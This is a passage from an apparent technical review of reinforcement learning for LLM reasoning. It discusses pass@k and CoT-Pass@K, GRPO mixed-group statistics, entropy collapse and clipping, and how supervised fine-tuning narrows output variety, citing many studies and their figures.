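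*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same estimator as pass@k but counts an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. If 4 of 16 attempts reach the right answer and only 1 of those 4 has correct reasoning, pass@4 is 0.73 and CoT-Pass@4 is 0.25.

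They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning, at up to 1,024 attempts. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed well ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, because the base model soon found correct solutions too, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

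Wen and colleagues had a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judge the reasoning in each solution several times, and they checked some of its verdicts on hard problems by hand. Random mistakes in the base model's favor would shrink the gap at large k, so they can't explain it. The judge may also reject sound but untidy solutions, which is more worrying because a base model probably writes them more often.

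Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read solutions themselves. They looked at the GSM8K school mathematics problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model and the trained model each solved 25 such problems. The base model reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of its 25, and the trained model on 23. On AIME 2024, the researchers removed 12 of the 30 problems because the base model could occasionally answer them without reasoning, and the pass@k curves for the remaining 18 still crossed.

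Lucky answers probably explain part of the base models' advantage at large k on AIME, but not all of it. The base models also overtook the trained ones on coding problems, where a program that passes a good set of tests is rarely a lucky guess.

### Longer training and help from a teacher

Another reply is that the early experiments stopped too soon. According to Wen and colleagues, the team behind ProRL, the long training run discussed above, suspected that earlier models had trained on a single domain, such as mathematics, and for too few steps to explore properly. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, on several kinds of task, with measures to prevent entropy collapse.

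Wu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ProRL, tested the ProRL models with thousands of attempts per question on most tasks. The second released version solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but it failed every attempt at 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Some of these changes are due to sampling luck, since a model can miss a question that it solves once in 10,000 attempts, but luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

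The results varied by task. On a hard graph-coloring puzzle, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, although both it and the starting model reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle types, including a different graph-coloring task, the first version of ProRL still beat the starting model at the largest k tested. On a puzzle about counting legs, it scored 28% with one attempt, against 4% for the starting model, but 30% against 40% with 1,024 attempts. Long training can therefore let a model solve some new problems, mostly outside mathematics, while making it unable to solve a larger number of others.

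*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, a September 2026 study, reaches a similar middle position. It looked at 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always took the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When the original model sampled its answers, it solved all 29 within 64 attempts and was right 23.5% of the time on a single attempt. In a separate experiment, training seemed to have leveled off, but 2,000 more steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper describes as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

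The largest reported gain in pass@256 comes from a curriculum, a training plan that adapts the difficulty of the problems to the model. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues sampled 256 attempts per training problem to find the ones a model rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to between 20 and 43 of those problems, ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the cycle twice. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the original models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

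Cai and colleagues also counted the problems each model failed to solve within 256 attempts. The total for the five original models was 538. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these and failed on 38 that they had previously solved.

The method also includes SFT on a stronger model's solutions, so the result does not show that reinforcement learning alone widens a model's range. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a teacher raises the whole pass@k curve. Cai and colleagues compared only the original models, ordinary RLVR and the full curriculum, so they can't tell how much the teacher contributed.

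Some of their scores are also odd. The trained Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 on MATH-500 is 63.9% in one table and 46.1% in another. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model that Wen and colleagues used to judge competition solutions, starts with a pass@256 of only 16.7% on AIME 2024. A limit on response length may have cut off its long answers. If so, part of the gain could come from learning to finish within the limit.

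### Cost, noise and other practical limits

Measuring pass@k at large k takes a lot of compute. For most of their mathematics comparisons, Wu and colleagues drew at least 4,096 responses to each of 1,547 questions, or more than six million responses per model. A team choosing among a dozen checkpoints will rarely generate that many for each one. Teams usually settle for a smaller k, which misses the rarest successes.

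The scores are also noisy, because many benchmarks are small. AIME has 30 problems a year, so one problem moves the score by 3.3 points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper on the statistics of small tests, says it is unclear how best to build a conventional confidence interval for pass@k and proposes a Bayesian model.

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly model rankings settle. They ran 11 models 80 times on each of four competition sets and compared rankings based on fewer runs with the ranking by average accuracy over all 80. On BrUMO 2025, rankings by pass@k needed about 49 runs on average to match this final ranking and stay matched, compared with 27 for rankings by accuracy. On AIME, the pass@k rankings often never matched it. Noise explains part of this. But the final ranking was based on accuracy, and a ranking by pass@8 can legitimately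 differ from it because models swap ranks as k grows.

Temperature matters more for pass@k than for ordinary accuracy. For one Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because extra variety helps when only one attempt has to succeed. But too much variety hurts. The base models that Yue and colleagues tested got worse at temperatures above 1.0. They ran their main comparison at 0.6 but sampled at 1.0 during training. A pass@k score measured at 0.6 is therefore only a rough guide to how often successes will appear in rollouts sampled at 1.0.

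On an easy test, pass@k can stay near 100% even when the model's range narrows. Wu and colleagues tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of reinforcement learning. Its pass@256 on AMC 2023 was 97.5% (39 of 40 problems) at every checkpoint. On the harder OlympiadBench, it fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over the same run.

Finally, pass@k depends on an accurate checker. Suppose a model never solves a problem, but the checker wrongly accepts 1% of its incorrect attempts. If these errors are independent, pass@1 is 1% and pass@256 is about 92%, when both should be zero. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found errors of this kind in code benchmarks, where some programs passed the standard unit tests but failed more thorough ones. Weaker models wrote such programs more often, so comparing models at large k can overrate the weaker one.

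Outside training, a high pass@k is useful only if someone can pick out the successful attempt. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, a model solved 15.9% of real software issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, when automatic tests identified the working solutions. On tasks without an automatic checker, the accuracy of answers chosen by majority vote or by reward models (models trained to score answers) stopped improving after several hundred samples.

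### Why pass@k and entropy are different quantities

Pass@k depends only on how often a model succeeds on each problem. Suppose a model gives only two different responses to a problem, a correct one with probability 0.25 and an incorrect one with probability 0.75. Its pass@8 is 90%. A second model also succeeds a quarter of the time, but its correct responses use a dozen different methods and its incorrect ones contain a thousand different mistakes. Its pass@8 is also 90%, although its entropy over complete responses is far higher.

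Swapping the first model's two probabilities would raise its pass@8 from 90% to 99.998%. Its entropy over complete responses would stay at 0.562 nats, because entropy doesn't depend on which responses are correct.

Pass@k therefore counts variety only when it leads to a correct answer on a problem the model would otherwise have missed. This makes it more relevant to reinforcement learning than entropy, and some researchers use pass@64 to predict how well a checkpoint will do after training. Entropy is much easier to measure because it requires neither a checker nor many attempts per problem, and a team can compute it from the rollouts it is already generating.

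Yue and colleagues tested whether lower entropy explained the trained models' lower pass@k at large k. They raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched that of its base model. On AMC 2023, this meant raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9, which increased entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly, but at large k the base model still solved more problems.

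## How reinforcement learning uses varied attempts and makes them less varied

GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of rollouts. How often those differences occur depends on the model's success rate on each problem, so pass@k is closely related to how much a run can learn, more so than entropy. Entropy usually falls during training, and researchers disagree about whether preventing this improves the final model.

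### How often a group is mixed

GRPO gives each rollout an advantage, a number that sets how strongly the update raises or lowers the probabilities of its tokens. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, write it as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and one rollout in eight succeeds. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.331, so the success has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. With four successes, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing.

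If each rollout succeeds independently with probability $p$, all of them succeed with probability $p^G$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The group is mixed in every other case:

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

The variance of the rewards also reflects how evenly the group splits. If a share $s$ of the rollouts succeeds, the variance is $s(1-s)$. Across many groups, $s$ has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)/G$, so the average of $s^2$ is $p^2 + p(1-p)/G$. Subtracting this from $p$ gives the expected reward variance:

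$$\mathbb{E}[s(1-s)] = p(1-p)\,\frac{G-1}{G}$$

For groups of eight:

| Success rate $p$ | At least one success | Mixed | Expected reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14.9% | 14.9% | 0.017 |
| 0.50 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 0.219 |
| 0.95 | 100.0% | 33.7% | 0.042 |

A problem can therefore be too easy as well as too hard. If training raises the success rate from 50% to 95%, about two-thirds of the groups on that problem stop contributing. Progress on the problem slows even if the model still uses many different approaches.

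Cui and colleagues remove groups with uniform rewards, so each update uses only mixed groups, but the model still has to generate the groups that are removed. At a success rate of 2%, it needs about seven groups, or 54 rollouts, to get a mixed one.

Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Clip-Cov, a GRPO variant described below, and the run lost almost all of its learning signal partway through. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 60.8% to 0.2%. Its responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share that contained a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every rollout failed, so most groups had no differences in reward that could have pushed the model back toward shorter responses, and accuracy stayed near zero.

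### From pass@k to mixed groups

Pass@G is the average probability that a group of $G$ rollouts contains at least one success. A run with groups of eight that visits every problem equally often should therefore find a success in a share of its groups equal to pass@8. To get the share of mixed groups, we subtract the groups in which every rollout succeeds:

$$\text{mixed share} = \text{pass@}G - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i^G$$

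Models with the same average accuracy can have different shares of mixed groups. Of the two models with 50% accuracy compared earlier, the one that solves each problem half of the time has 99% mixed groups, and the one that always solves the same half of the problems has none. A third model that succeeds 10% of the time on half of the problems and 90% of the time on the others also has 50% accuracy, and 57% of its groups are mixed.

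Pass@8 alone can mislead too. It is 50% for a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, and also for a model that solves every problem with probability 0.083 per attempt. Only the second model produces mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures, and it does so about half of the time. Teams can count mixed groups directly, using the prompts, temperature and group size they plan to train with.

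### Why reinforcing successes lowers entropy

Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, so the entropy is 0.325 nats. If the first token leads to a correct answer and an update doubles its odds, its probability rises to 0.947 and the entropy falls to 0.206. If the second token leads to a correct answer instead and its odds double, its probability rises to 0.182 and the entropy rises to 0.474. Reinforcing the less likely token spreads out the distribution at first, but once that token becomes the more likely of the two, reinforcing it further lowers the entropy again.

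Cui and colleagues generalize this to the whole vocabulary. A language model computes a score called a logit for each token and converts the logits into probabilities. For a small update, the change in entropy at one position is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}\big(\log \pi(v),\ \Delta z(v)\big)$$

where $\Delta z(v)$ is the change in the logit of token $v$ and the covariance is taken over tokens drawn from the model. In the basic policy gradient method, which moves the model in the direction that most increases expected reward, the change in the logit is the learning rate $\eta$ times the token's probability times its advantage. Substituting this gives

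$$\Delta H \approx -\,\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log \pi(v),\ \pi(v)A(v)\big)$$

Entropy falls when likely tokens tend to have high advantages. This is normal for a pretrained model, because the tokens it prefers are right more often than not. In a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between a token's likelihood and its advantage stayed positive throughout, and was larger on easy problems, where the model's preferences were more reliable.

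The derivation assumes that the model has separate parameters for every context, but a real model shares its parameters across all contexts. The approximation still seems to hold. Yu and colleagues computed the predicted change between neighboring checkpoints in 11 runs. The predicted change had the right sign in 42 of 44 cases, and the median error in its size was 12.7%.

A few tokens account for much of the effect. At the first training step, Cui and colleagues measured an average covariance of 0.003 over all tokens and 5.654 over the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance.

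To test how successes affect entropy, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only part of the signal in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. Entropy fell to 0.015 nats when they discarded the tokens with negative advantages, but was 0.884 nats when they discarded those with positive advantages. Lowering the probability of a failed attempt shifts probability to everything else the model might have written, which tends to preserve variety.

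### Entropy and accuracy over a training run

Cui and colleagues tracked entropy and accuracy in 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used no entropy bonus and no penalty for moving away from the original model. Entropy fell steeply at the start of every run and continued toward zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then leveled off. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800, both figures were above 93%.

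Within each run, a simple curve fitted the relation between accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. Three reinforcement learning algorithms produced the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B. If entropy falls to zero, accuracy reaches $b-a$, which Cui and colleagues interpret as a ceiling.

Suppose $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.5$, values chosen only for illustration. Accuracy is then 22.8% at an entropy of 1 nat and 38.9% at 0.1 nats, with a ceiling of 40%. A run whose entropy has fallen from 1 nat to 0.1 can therefore gain only about one more percentage point.

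Cui and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of runs on Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200 steps. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points for mathematics and 1.2 for code.

### Clipping, repeated updates and training data

Generating rollouts is slow, so GRPO implementations usually make several updates on each batch. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the rollouts, so researchers call the remaining updates off-policy. GRPO limits this drift with a method called clipping, which divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model sampled it. If the token has a positive advantage, the algorithm stops raising its probability once this ratio exceeds an upper limit, usually 1.2. If the advantage is negative, it stops lowering the probability once the ratio falls below a lower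 limit, usually 0.8.

The upper limit mainly restricts unlikely tokens. In a successful attempt, a token with a probability of 1% stops gaining at 1.2%, but one with a probability of 90% would have to reach 108% to hit the limit. Likely tokens can therefore keep gaining probability after unlikely ones have stopped, which lowers entropy. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 to counteract this. The lower limit has the opposite effect on entropy, because it stops training from pushing unlikely tokens in failed attempts down further.

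Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed the two limits using random rewards. Because these rewards are unrelated to the answers, the ordinary learning terms cancel to a first approximation, leaving only the effects of clipping. They found that the limits change entropy in the directions described above, but this result depends on a few tokens holding most of the probability, as they generally do in pretrained language models.

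Jin and colleagues varied the limits in experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with 64 attempts per problem:

| Allowed ratio | Entropy | Accuracy | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 (default) | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| 0.8 to 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| 0.72 to 1.2 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| 0.88 to 1.2 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
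| No limits | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |

Raising the upper limit by 0.08 increased entropy thirtyfold. Removing both limits also increased it, so in this setup the upper limit seems to have lowered entropy more than the lower limit raised it.

More updates per batch strengthen clipping's effect on entropy. With the default clipping limits, entropy was 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. With DAPO's limits, entropy rose, and extra updates made it rise faster. Going from one update to four with the default limits raised average accuracy by less than a percentage point and lowered pass@64 by about three points.

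The variety of the training problems also affects entropy. Jin and colleagues built smaller training sets from a pool of about 17,000 problems, either by choosing problems at random or by grouping similar ones. Smaller sets led to lower entropy, and sets of similar problems led to lower entropy than random sets at every size except one. Yet a model trained on 616 similar problems performed about as well as one trained on the full pool.

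Even rounding can reduce entropy. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, found that common training software rounds log-probabilities to a 16-bit format before it computes the ratio. The rounding errors make the ratio slightly too large on average, so tokens reach the upper limit too soon and the lower limit too late, both of which reduce entropy. The rounding changed the treatment of fewer than 0.1% of tokens. But when they removed the rounding and trained in a more precise 16-bit format, DAPO's entropy on one task rose rapidly instead of collapsing. They suggest that some published cases of entropy collapse were artifacts of numerical precision.

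### Attempts to keep entropy high

Low entropy may limit a model's performance, so Cui and colleagues first tried to raise it in the standard way, by adding a reward for entropy. Small bonuses had little effect, and a large one made entropy grow uncontrollably. An intermediate bonus kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point also stabilized entropy, but lowered accuracy.

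Two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, target the few tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov randomly picks some of these tokens (two in every 10,000 tokens overall) and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov keeps the high-covariance tokens in the update but penalizes changes to their probabilities. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, GRPO averaged 45.8% over seven mathematics benchmarks, Clip-Cov 50.3% and KL-Cov 52.2%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains over GRPO were only about two points. When entropy leveled off under GRPO, it was more than ten times as high under KL-Cov.

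This is good evidence that the methods can help, but not that more entropy is better. Cui and colleagues adjusted their methods to produce different levels of entropy and saw no relation between entropy and performance. They leave open whether an optimal level exists.

Jin and colleagues tested a wider range of methods. They trained 19 variants from the same model, with entropies from 0.015 to 0.884, but average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks stayed between 42.2% and 45.7%. The two most accurate variants had very different entropies. The first, which adjusts the weight of successful tokens to keep entropy near 0.2, scored 45.7%. The second scored 45.5% with an entropy of 0.017. It used a method from Cheng and colleagues that adds a token-entropy term to the advantage to encourage exploration, but here it made the entropy collapse worse.

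Pass@64 shows a clearer pattern. Four variants had an entropy below 0.02 and ten had an entropy above 0.1. Averaging the published scores within these two sets gives:

| Entropy | Variants | Mean accuracy | Mean pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | 4 | 44.2% | 69.4% |
| Above 0.1 | 10 | 44.2% | 73.6% |

Every variant in the second set had a higher pass@64 than every variant in the first. Two of the four low-entropy variants scored below the untrained model's 68.4%. The methods differ in more than entropy, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, near-zero entropy went with a narrower range of solvable problems and no difference in accuracy. Above 0.1, more entropy brought no further benefit. The variant with the highest entropy had a pass@64 of 73.5%, about the average for its set.

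### Tool use and competition mathematics

Petrenko and colleagues make a broader case for controlling entropy. They ran experiments on two tasks with Qwen3 models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, repeating each run three times. In AppWorld, the model writes code to operate simulated apps, and tests check whether it has completed the user's request. In the other task, the model solves AIME problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response.

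They also tested two methods of their own. REPO-R starts from GRPO and increases the advantage of unlikely tokens in successful attempts, while reducing the penalty on unlikely tokens in failed ones. ADAPO starts from DAPO and moves the upper clipping limit between 1.2 and 1.32. Both measure entropy during training and adjust to keep it near its initial value. They used RLOO, with a single update per batch, as a strictly on-policy comparison.

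The table shows mean scores for the larger model on AppWorld's harder test set and on AIME 2024. Each entropy figure is the change from the starting model to the selected checkpoint:

| Method | AppWorld entropy | AppWorld score | AIME entropy | AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −57% | 46% | +40% | 51% |
| RLOO | −36% | 61% | +28% | 53% |
| REPO-R | +7% | 54% | +117% | 49% |
| ADAPO | +102% | 58% | +198% | 46% |
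| DAPO | +298% | 52% | +519% | 43% |

On AppWorld, GRPO lost the most entropy and had the lowest score of the five algorithms. The fairest comparison is with REPO-R, which is GRPO with entropy control added, and it scored eight points higher. With the smaller model, the difference was four points, 25% against 21%. But RLOO had the best score in the table, and it lost more than a third of its entropy. ADAPO beat DAPO while increasing entropy much less, so part of ADAPO's advantage may come from preventing too much randomness.

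On AIME, the order is reversed, and the more any of the five methods increased entropy, the lower it scored. The smaller model scored about the same with every method, between 43% and 47%. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's developers had already optimized it heavily for this kind of problem, leaving little to discover, whereas AppWorld requires the model to find new ways of working.

Results with a different starting model support part of that explanation. Before training, the Qwen3 models completed fewer than 10% of the tasks in AppWorld's easier test set, while Qwen2.5-32B completed nearly 40%. With Qwen2.5-32B, four algorithms finished within three points of one another on that set and within four on the harder one. Exploration probably matters less when a model already succeeds often. An algorithm's effect on entropy also depends on the starting model. With GRPO-style training,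 entropy collapsed quickly in Qwen3 but not in Qwen2.5, while with RLOO it collapsed quickly in Qwen2.5 but not in Qwen3.

Petrenko and colleagues argue that models should be compared by their total entropy over the whole run, not by their final entropy. They plot test accuracy against cumulative entropy and find a positive correlation. However, cumulative entropy grows with every training step, and accuracy usually rises with training too, so some of the correlation would appear even if entropy had no effect.

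### Training on a second task

Petrenko and colleagues also used checkpoints with different entropies as starting models for more reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-8B on AIME problems with GRPO, DAPO or REPO-R, took the best checkpoint from each, and continued training on AppWorld. They then repeated the experiment in the opposite order.

The GRPO checkpoints learned the second task poorly, whichever task came first. The DAPO and REPO-R checkpoints started the second task with much more entropy and kept improving, especially REPO-R. A model whose entropy has collapsed can therefore score well on its first task and still be a bad starting point for another.

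The gap in the second stage could be partly due to the algorithm used in that stage rather than the checkpoint's entropy. Each model seems to have continued with the algorithm that trained it in the first stage, and GRPO also did worse on AppWorld when it started from the original model. Training all three checkpoints with the same algorithm would separate the two effects.

### When rankings do not follow entropy

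Yu and colleagues reach a more skeptical conclusion from the six-algorithm comparison described earlier, which used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Every run used the same 8,000 mathematics problems, and the other settings were fixed within each model size. GTPO had near-zero entropy and the lowest pass@64, but its accuracy on MATH-500 was only slightly below plain GRPO's.

Among the other algorithms, entropy predicted accuracy poorly. With the smaller model, Clip-Cov finished with one of the lowest entropies but the best average accuracy over five benchmarks, 27.8%. KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training but averaged 23.4%, barely above the untrained model's 23.1%. With the larger model, KL-Cov was the best of the six at 35.7%, against 31.7% for GRPO. The benefit that Cui and colleagues reported for KL-Cov therefore reappeared only with the larger model.

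The best algorithm also depended on the measure. With the larger model, DAPO had the highest MATH-500 accuracy, 77.2%, but EP-GRPO had a higher pass@64, 94.8% against 92.6%. EP-GRPO also kept 96.2% of the original model's effective number of solution strategies, compared with 88.8% for DAPO. Algorithms that kept more strategies tended to have a higher pass@64, with a rank correlation of 0.81 for the smaller model and 1.00 for the larger, though these covered only six and five algorithms. This fits the idea that variety helps when it consists of different ways to reach a correct answer.

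Noise is a serious problem for the claim that rankings do not follow entropy. Yu and colleagues ran each algorithm only once at each size, and two of their five benchmarks are AIME sets with 30 problems each, so one more correct AIME answer raises the five-benchmark average by 0.67 points. This much noise could easily hide a modest benefit from entropy. Their results are strong evidence against using entropy to rank algorithms, but weaker evidence that entropy has no effect.

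The two 2026 studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Petrenko and colleagues found their clearest gains on a task that the model almost always failed at first, and their AIME results do not favor higher entropy. Yu and colleagues tested only mathematics. In both studies, the algorithm that lost the most entropy did badly on at least one measure, while the algorithms that kept more had no consistent ranking.

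### What the fitted law shows about cause

Cui and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as trading entropy for reward, with performance stalling when the entropy runs out. Their curve is consistent with that description, but also with entropy having no effect on accuracy. Reinforcing correct answers that the model already favors raises accuracy and lowers entropy at the same time. Both change quickly at first and slowly later, when most groups have uniform rewards. Two quantities that change together in this way will lie on a smooth curve, so entropy could predict accuracy without affecting it.

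Experiments that intervene on entropy are more informative. Jin and colleagues measured their model's entropy before training and added an entropy bonus whenever it fell below that value. Entropy dropped at first, then returned to about its starting value and stayed there while accuracy continued to rise. On AIME 2024, the model reached 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for GRPO with the same number of updates per batch. Accuracy can therefore improve without a lasting loss of entropy. KL-Cov also kept entropy high and finished with better scores than GRPO. In the ProRL run discussed above, token entropy and accuracy rose together.

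Lowering entropy can improve accuracy on its own. Petrenko and colleagues cite work in which models improved when trained only to minimize their entropy, with no information about which answers were correct. They attribute the improvement to concentrating probability on answers the model already preferred, which helps if those preferences are mostly right. But in experiments by Jin and colleagues, the variant with the lowest entropy, trained without negative advantages, scored 42.3%, below GRPO's 45.0%.

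Cui and colleagues say the law may not be universal, since studies with other models or with off-policy data have found different patterns. The law describes runs in which nobody intervenes to control entropy, and in those runs it is useful for recognizing when accuracy is about to level off.

The law also does not predict a better final result for a starting model with higher entropy, because the ceiling, $b-a$, does not include the starting entropy. With the illustrative values above, a run that starts at 1 nat has an initial accuracy of 22.8% and one that starts at 0.3 nats has 36.5%, but both end at 40%. The first has more to gain only because its initial accuracy is lower. SFT could change $a$ and $b$ as well as the entropy, and finding the new values requires running reinforcement learning for at least a few dozen steps from each checkpoint.

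## How the amount of supervised fine-tuning changes entropy and pass@k

A model's next-token entropy usually falls as SFT continues. For k above 1, pass@k often rises during the first epochs (passes through the training data) and then falls while pass@1 is still improving. In several experiments, very long SFT also weakened later reinforcement learning, though it is less clear that lost entropy was the reason.

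### Why imitating one trace lowers entropy

SFT minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which at each position is the negative log-probability of the token in the trace. If $y$ is that token and $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_v}\big[-\log \pi(y)\big] = \pi(v) - \mathbf{1}[v = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the trace's token and 0 for every other token. Training moves against the gradient, so each update raises the logit of the trace's token and lowers all the others. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, conclude that SFT systematically sharpens the distribution.

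Suppose again that the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. If the trace contains the likelier token, training keeps raising its probability, by smaller and smaller amounts as it approaches 1, and the entropy falls from 0.325 nats toward zero. If the trace contains the less likely token, the entropy first rises to 0.693 nats and then falls, as in reinforcement learning. This may be why Fu, Chen and colleagues saw the entropy of their base model rise briefly at the start of SFT before a sustained decline.

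Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's next-token probabilities match how often each token follows the same context in the training data. If the training set contained 100 traces for the same problem, identical up to this position, and 60 continued with the first token and 40 with the second, the loss would be lowest at probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, an entropy of 0.673 nats. With one trace per problem, the data contain only one continuation, so the loss is lowest when the model gives it all the probability.

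In the first epoch, the model has not yet seen a given training trace, so it has to predict from similar passages in other traces. Those passages continue in different ways, which leaves the model somewhat uncertain. In later epochs, it can begin to recall the trace itself. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded a training loss of 0.111 after 2 epochs and 0.002 after 32, which correspond to typical probabilities of 89% and 99.8% for the trace's next token. At 89% per token, the model would almost never reproduce a 300-token trace word for word, while at 99.8% it would do so more than half the time.

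Memorizing traces matters more when the model also becomes less uncertain about new problems. *Light-IF* (2025), a study of models that follow complex instructions, found that entropy also fell on examples outside the training set, and that this hurt later reinforcement learning. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that token entropy collapsed rapidly during SFT.

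*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a possible cause with a much simpler model, a linear classifier that learns to tell two groups of points apart. Once the classifier gets every training example right, training can reduce the loss further just by making the weights larger. Larger weights push its probabilities toward 0 or 1, including those for new examples that it gets wrong.

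For example, suppose a classifier gives the right answer a probability of 0.73 on one test problem and 0.27 on another. If its weights grow fourfold, these probabilities become 0.98 and 0.02. Average accuracy stays at 50%, but pass@8 falls from 96% to 57%. Dang and colleagues think something similar probably happens in language models, though the proof they cite (Soudry et al., 2018) covers only linear models.

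### Pass@k peaks before pass@1

Dang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, for 10 epochs on 30,000 rephrased problems from GSM8K and MATH. They sampled 100 solutions to each test problem. Pass@1 kept improving as fine-tuning continued, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. Cobbe and colleagues found the same pattern on GSM8K in 2021.

Later Gemma checkpoints gave fewer different answers to each GSM8K problem and used fewer different sequences of arithmetic operations. Success rates also moved toward the extremes, so that the model solved a given problem nearly every time or hardly ever. For two attempts, the effect on the score is exact:

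$$\text{pass@}2 = 1 - (1-\bar{p})^2 - \text{Var}(p)$$

Here $\bar{p}$ and $\text{Var}(p)$ are the mean and variance of the success rate across problems. SFT raises the mean, which increases pass@2, but it also raises the variance, which reduces pass@2. For larger k, Dang and colleagues derive an upper limit on pass@k that depends on the same two quantities.

Some loss of variety is unavoidable, because if a problem has only one right answer, a model that always solves it can't vary its answer. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) examined whether rising accuracy explains the whole loss, using checkpoints of Qwen3-8B from SFT on playing games. Variety fell mostly in the first few epochs, much faster than accuracy improved. Models trained with plain SFT were often almost deterministic long before they played well, so they had lost more variety than their accuracy required.

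Pass@k does not always fall, however. Dang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on OpenThoughts-114k, a set of mathematics, science and coding questions with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2024, pass@16 and pass@32 did not fall, but their growth slowed from about the third epoch, while pass@1 rose at a constant rate. The larger and broader dataset may have prevented a decline, or five epochs may have been too few for pass@k to peak.

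### A model trained for 32 epochs

Liu and colleagues took overtraining much further. They fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, a model whose pretraining data excluded the test problems, on 100,000 mathematics examples. To let overtraining have its full effect, they kept the learning rate constant and turned off weight decay, which normally limits weight growth. They compared an undertrained checkpoint, one with 2 epochs of SFT, and one with 32.

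They published pass@1 on MATH-500 and the gap between pass@1 and pass@K. Adding the two gives pass@K, where K is probably 4, the number of attempts they drew per problem:

| Checkpoint | Entropy (nats) | pass@1 | Gap (points) | pass@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undertrained | 0.281 | 9.7% | 13.7 | 23.4% |
| 2 epochs | 0.184 | 15.2% | 15.3 | 30.5% |
| 32 epochs | 0.024 | 15.8% | 11.2 | 27.0% |

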